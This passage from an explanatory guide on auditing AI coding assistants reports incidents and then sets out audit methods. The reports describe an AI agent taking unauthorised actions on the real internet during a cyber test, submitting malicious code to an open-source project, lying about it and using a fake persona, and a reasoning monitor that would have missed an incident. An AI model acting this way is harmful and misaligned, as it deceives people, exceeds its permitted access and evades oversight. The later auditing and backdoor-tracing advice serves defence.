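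Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no sign of a goal beyond the exercise. It remains uncertain whether the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation was genuine. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, but it would have missed this incident because it relied on the model's explanation that nothing was real. Auditors should therefore check an agent's actions separately from its reasons for them.

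### False identities on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another incident on 4 August 2026 in its *Incident Report*. Seven models tried to break into simulated networks in a test. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

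In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to myNetwork, an open-source network scanner. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a warning, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story. The agent denied that the code was harmful. It then used a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer, to support the first account and press the maintainer to accept the change.

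Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt himself. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he ran the code in an isolated environment and used Claude to help analyse it, which confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI discovered the activity separately on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic.

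SC Media reports that the agent wrongly concluded that infecting the project would help it control its target, because the domain of the developer's email address matched one it had found in the test network's records. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with correct instructions.

AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but adds that the agent seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

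These numbers are a poor guide to how often a coding assistant would behave this way. All 17 of Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs, and those runs were not independent, because some agents left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The task was to attack a system, and the usual filters were off. AISI has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing.

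The incident shows maintainers why comments from unfamiliar accounts are weak evidence that a change is safe, since one agent can write all of them. Demir ran the code in isolation and got evidence that the agent couldn't explain away.

### Listing what the request doesn't explain

An auditor can look for unrequested content by asking what each part of an answer is for. Suppose an assistant returns this invented code for the Flask profile page:

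```python
import requests
from flask_profile_tools import clean_name

@app.route("/profile")
def profile():
    username = clean_name(request.args.get("username", ""))
    requests.post("https://stats.example.com/hit", json={"page": "profile"})
    return render_template("profile.html", username=username)
```

The request explains the route, the username and the template, but not why the page needs `flask_profile_tools` or why it uses `requests`, a well-known package, to contact another server every time somebody opens it. Neither is necessarily malicious. The model may have invented `flask_profile_tools`, and it may have copied the call to the server from other pages in the project that count their visitors.

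| Unexplained item | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | The model invented the name or habitually uses the package | Whether it exists, who published it and when |
| Network call | The project's other pages collect statistics in the same way | Who controls the address and what data it receives |
| Encoded string | It contains a small image or test data | What it says when decoded, without running the result |
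| Invisible character | It belongs to an emoji or somebody pasted it from a web page | Its Unicode number and whether the text needs it |
| Comment | It is a licence notice or an imitation of a programmer's joke | Whether it promotes a product or gives instructions to another AI tool |

The auditor should do this for everything the assistant wrote, including settings files and pull request descriptions. The auditor should also do it for an agent's logs, because an agent can publish a package or create an account without leaving a trace in the project's code.

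Next, the auditor repeats the request in about ten fresh sessions and compares the lists. Each session should start from a clean copy of the project, or the assistant may find the package in a file it changed last time and use it again. If the assistant invents a different package each time, it has a general habit of inventing names. If it always contacts the same address, the address has a specific source, perhaps a harmless project file. FreqRank can help by ranking the text that the answers share.

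### Finding the layer at fault

To find the source of a recurring item, the auditor sends the same request to the same model version without the extension, stored memories, rule files or project files. If the item still appears, as invented packages usually do, the model can produce it without them. If it disappears, the auditor restores one layer at a time until it returns. Presumably, restoring the product would have brought back Copilot's tips, and restoring the rule file would have brought back Pillar's script.

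The number of repeats needed depends on how often the item originally appeared. If it appeared in 30% of the full product's answers and removing the layers made no difference, ten answers in a row would lack it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If it appeared in only 2%, the auditor would need about 150 answers without it (by the rule of three) to conclude that removing the layers made a difference.

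Sometimes an item returns only when two layers are both present. For example, a rule file may contain an instruction to copy the style of existing pages, and one of those pages may contain the network call. Restoring either file alone would not bring the call back. The auditor can catch this by also starting with the full product and removing one layer at a time.

If a model stops adding an unrequested network call when the project files are removed, the model may still be at fault, because the files may have contained the trigger for a backdoor. The auditor can give the same files and request to several unrelated models. If they all add the call, the files probably contain an instruction or example that the models are following. If only the original model adds it, the auditor should look for the part of the files that causes it by removing half of them at a time.
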